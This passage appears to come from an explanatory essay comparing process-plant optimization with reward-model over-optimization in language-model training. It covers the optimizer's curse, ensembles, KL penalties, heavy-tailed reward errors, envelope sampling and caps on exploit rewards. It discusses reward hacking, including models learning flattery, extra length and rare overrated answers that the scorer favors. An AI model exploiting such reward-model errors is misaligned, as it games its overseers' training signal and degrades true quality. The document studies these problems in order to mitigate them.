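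Both kinds of optimizer choose using imperfect estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies to both. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) cites Smith and Winkler on this effect in language models that choose among changes to themselves based on measured performance. Suppose a change lowers performance by e and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. If the system accepts the change only when its measured effect is positive, the accepted measurements overstate the effect by 1.53e on average, so the harmful change appears to be a gain of about 0.5e.

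Gao and colleagues derive a correction for the simplest case, in which the score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. When the score rises, the expected true reward rises by a fraction of that amount, equal to Smith and Winkler's shrinkage weight. With this kind of error alone, the expected true reward would never fall as the score rose. They attribute the observed fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the data, the model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

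The plant counterpart is a slope with the wrong sign, as in the refitted straight-line model that settled above the one-variable plant's best feed.

Ensembles also have the same strengths and weaknesses in both fields. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two cautious ways to combine scores from several reward models, taking the lowest or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Both prevented over-optimization in best-of-n sampling, but reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty. The second method resembles the one-standard-deviation margin in the building trial by Luo and colleagues. These rules do not detect an error that all the models share. In the vinyl acetate study by Dake and colleagues, 20 networks predicted nearly the same concentrations, but most misplaced the optimum.

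### What can be measured, and when

Each time a plant settles, its instruments measure the temperature, the pressure and often the product purity, so engineers can see which limit the model got wrong and by how much. A human comparison of two answers shows only which is better, and someone has to be paid to make it.

Modifier adaptation depends on such measurements and needs more of them for each extra decision variable. The language model in most of Gao and colleagues' experiments had 1.2 billion parameters, so nobody could perturb them one at a time and ask people to judge the results. A company can still measure the slope in a single direction by having people compare the current model's answers with those of an earlier version. If quality has stopped rising, training should stop. As with the power-generating kite, this check finds only the best point along the directions measured.

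In other respects, language models are easier to test than plants. A plant runs at one operating point at a time and may need hours to settle, and a bad trial can break equipment. A language model can produce thousands of answers at once for many people to judge, and a bad answer shown only to these judges normally does no harm.

The choice of answers to label matters as much as their number. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model with one good answer and many bad ones that the scorer overrates. Labels correct the score only for the answers that received them. If there are 100 bad answers with a combined probability of 0.1%, the paper's formulas imply that 71,000 labels on the starting model's ordinary answers would, with 95% probability, leave a trained model that gives a bad answer more than 10% of the time. About 1,500 labels would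 be enough if the sampling favored answers that optimization could make common. This method, called envelope sampling, also reduced over-optimization in experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, where labels on the starting model's answers did not. The theory assumes that the true reward is close to the current score, which users typically cannot verify, according to the paper.

Margins set from random points had the same weakness in the tests of learned plant constraints by Thind and colleagues.

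### Boundaries and graded scores

The most dangerous errors in a plant model are optimistic ones at an active constraint, because they put the plant over a limit. A reward model has no such limit, and quality rises, peaks and then declines as optimization against it continues. Over-optimization is therefore more like a misplaced interior optimum, such as those in the vinyl acetate benchmark, than a broken pressure limit.

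A back-off therefore has no exact counterpart in a graded score. The nearest equivalent is a pessimistic score, such as the one in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each answer's reward. This penalty makes answers with uncertain rewards less attractive but does not forbid them.

Developers can add a boundary. One method in *IR³* (2026) splits the learned reward into a clean part and a part that rewards exploits, then caps the average of the second part. A multiplier rises when the average exceeds the cap and falls when it is below, much as a plant controller adjusts a Lagrange multiplier until a measured limit holds. But the plant controller uses a sensor, whereas the cap applies to a network's estimate. The cap also limits only the average, so individual answers can still exceed it.

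### Rare, extreme errors

A KL penalty limits how much probability training can move, but not how extreme the favored answers are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this matters when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-billion probability of giving an answer that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds one point to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.013. If errors of a million points have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, the same gain requires a KL divergence of 0.00003. In both cases nearly all the answers stay the same, so true quality hardly changes. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a one-point gain would require a KL divergence of at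 least 0.5.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty has the opposite effect and raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with an extreme score. A language model that produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. They did not search all possible texts, and they doubt that the errors are independent of quality. If the errors are not independent, that could explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models look light-tailed.

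Common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) added heavy-tailed errors to the training signal to test a penalty based on a different divergence.

A plant's trust region, by contrast, limits the size of every move. If the model's profit slope is wrong by at most 2 and the plant may move the feed by at most 0.1, the predicted gain is wrong by at most 0.2, so no rare point within the region can have an error of 1,000. Physical laws built into the model also limit the error. Each molecule of vinyl acetate needs one molecule of ethylene, so a model that enforces the mass balance cannot predict more product than the ethylene feed allows, whereas a black-box network can.

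The trust region assumes that the error in the model's slope is bounded. Near a runaway reaction, a small rise in temperature can change the heat release abruptly, and a model fitted at cooler conditions may not capture this. Short steps are then not enough, and the plant still needs a limit on the measured temperature, with a back-off.
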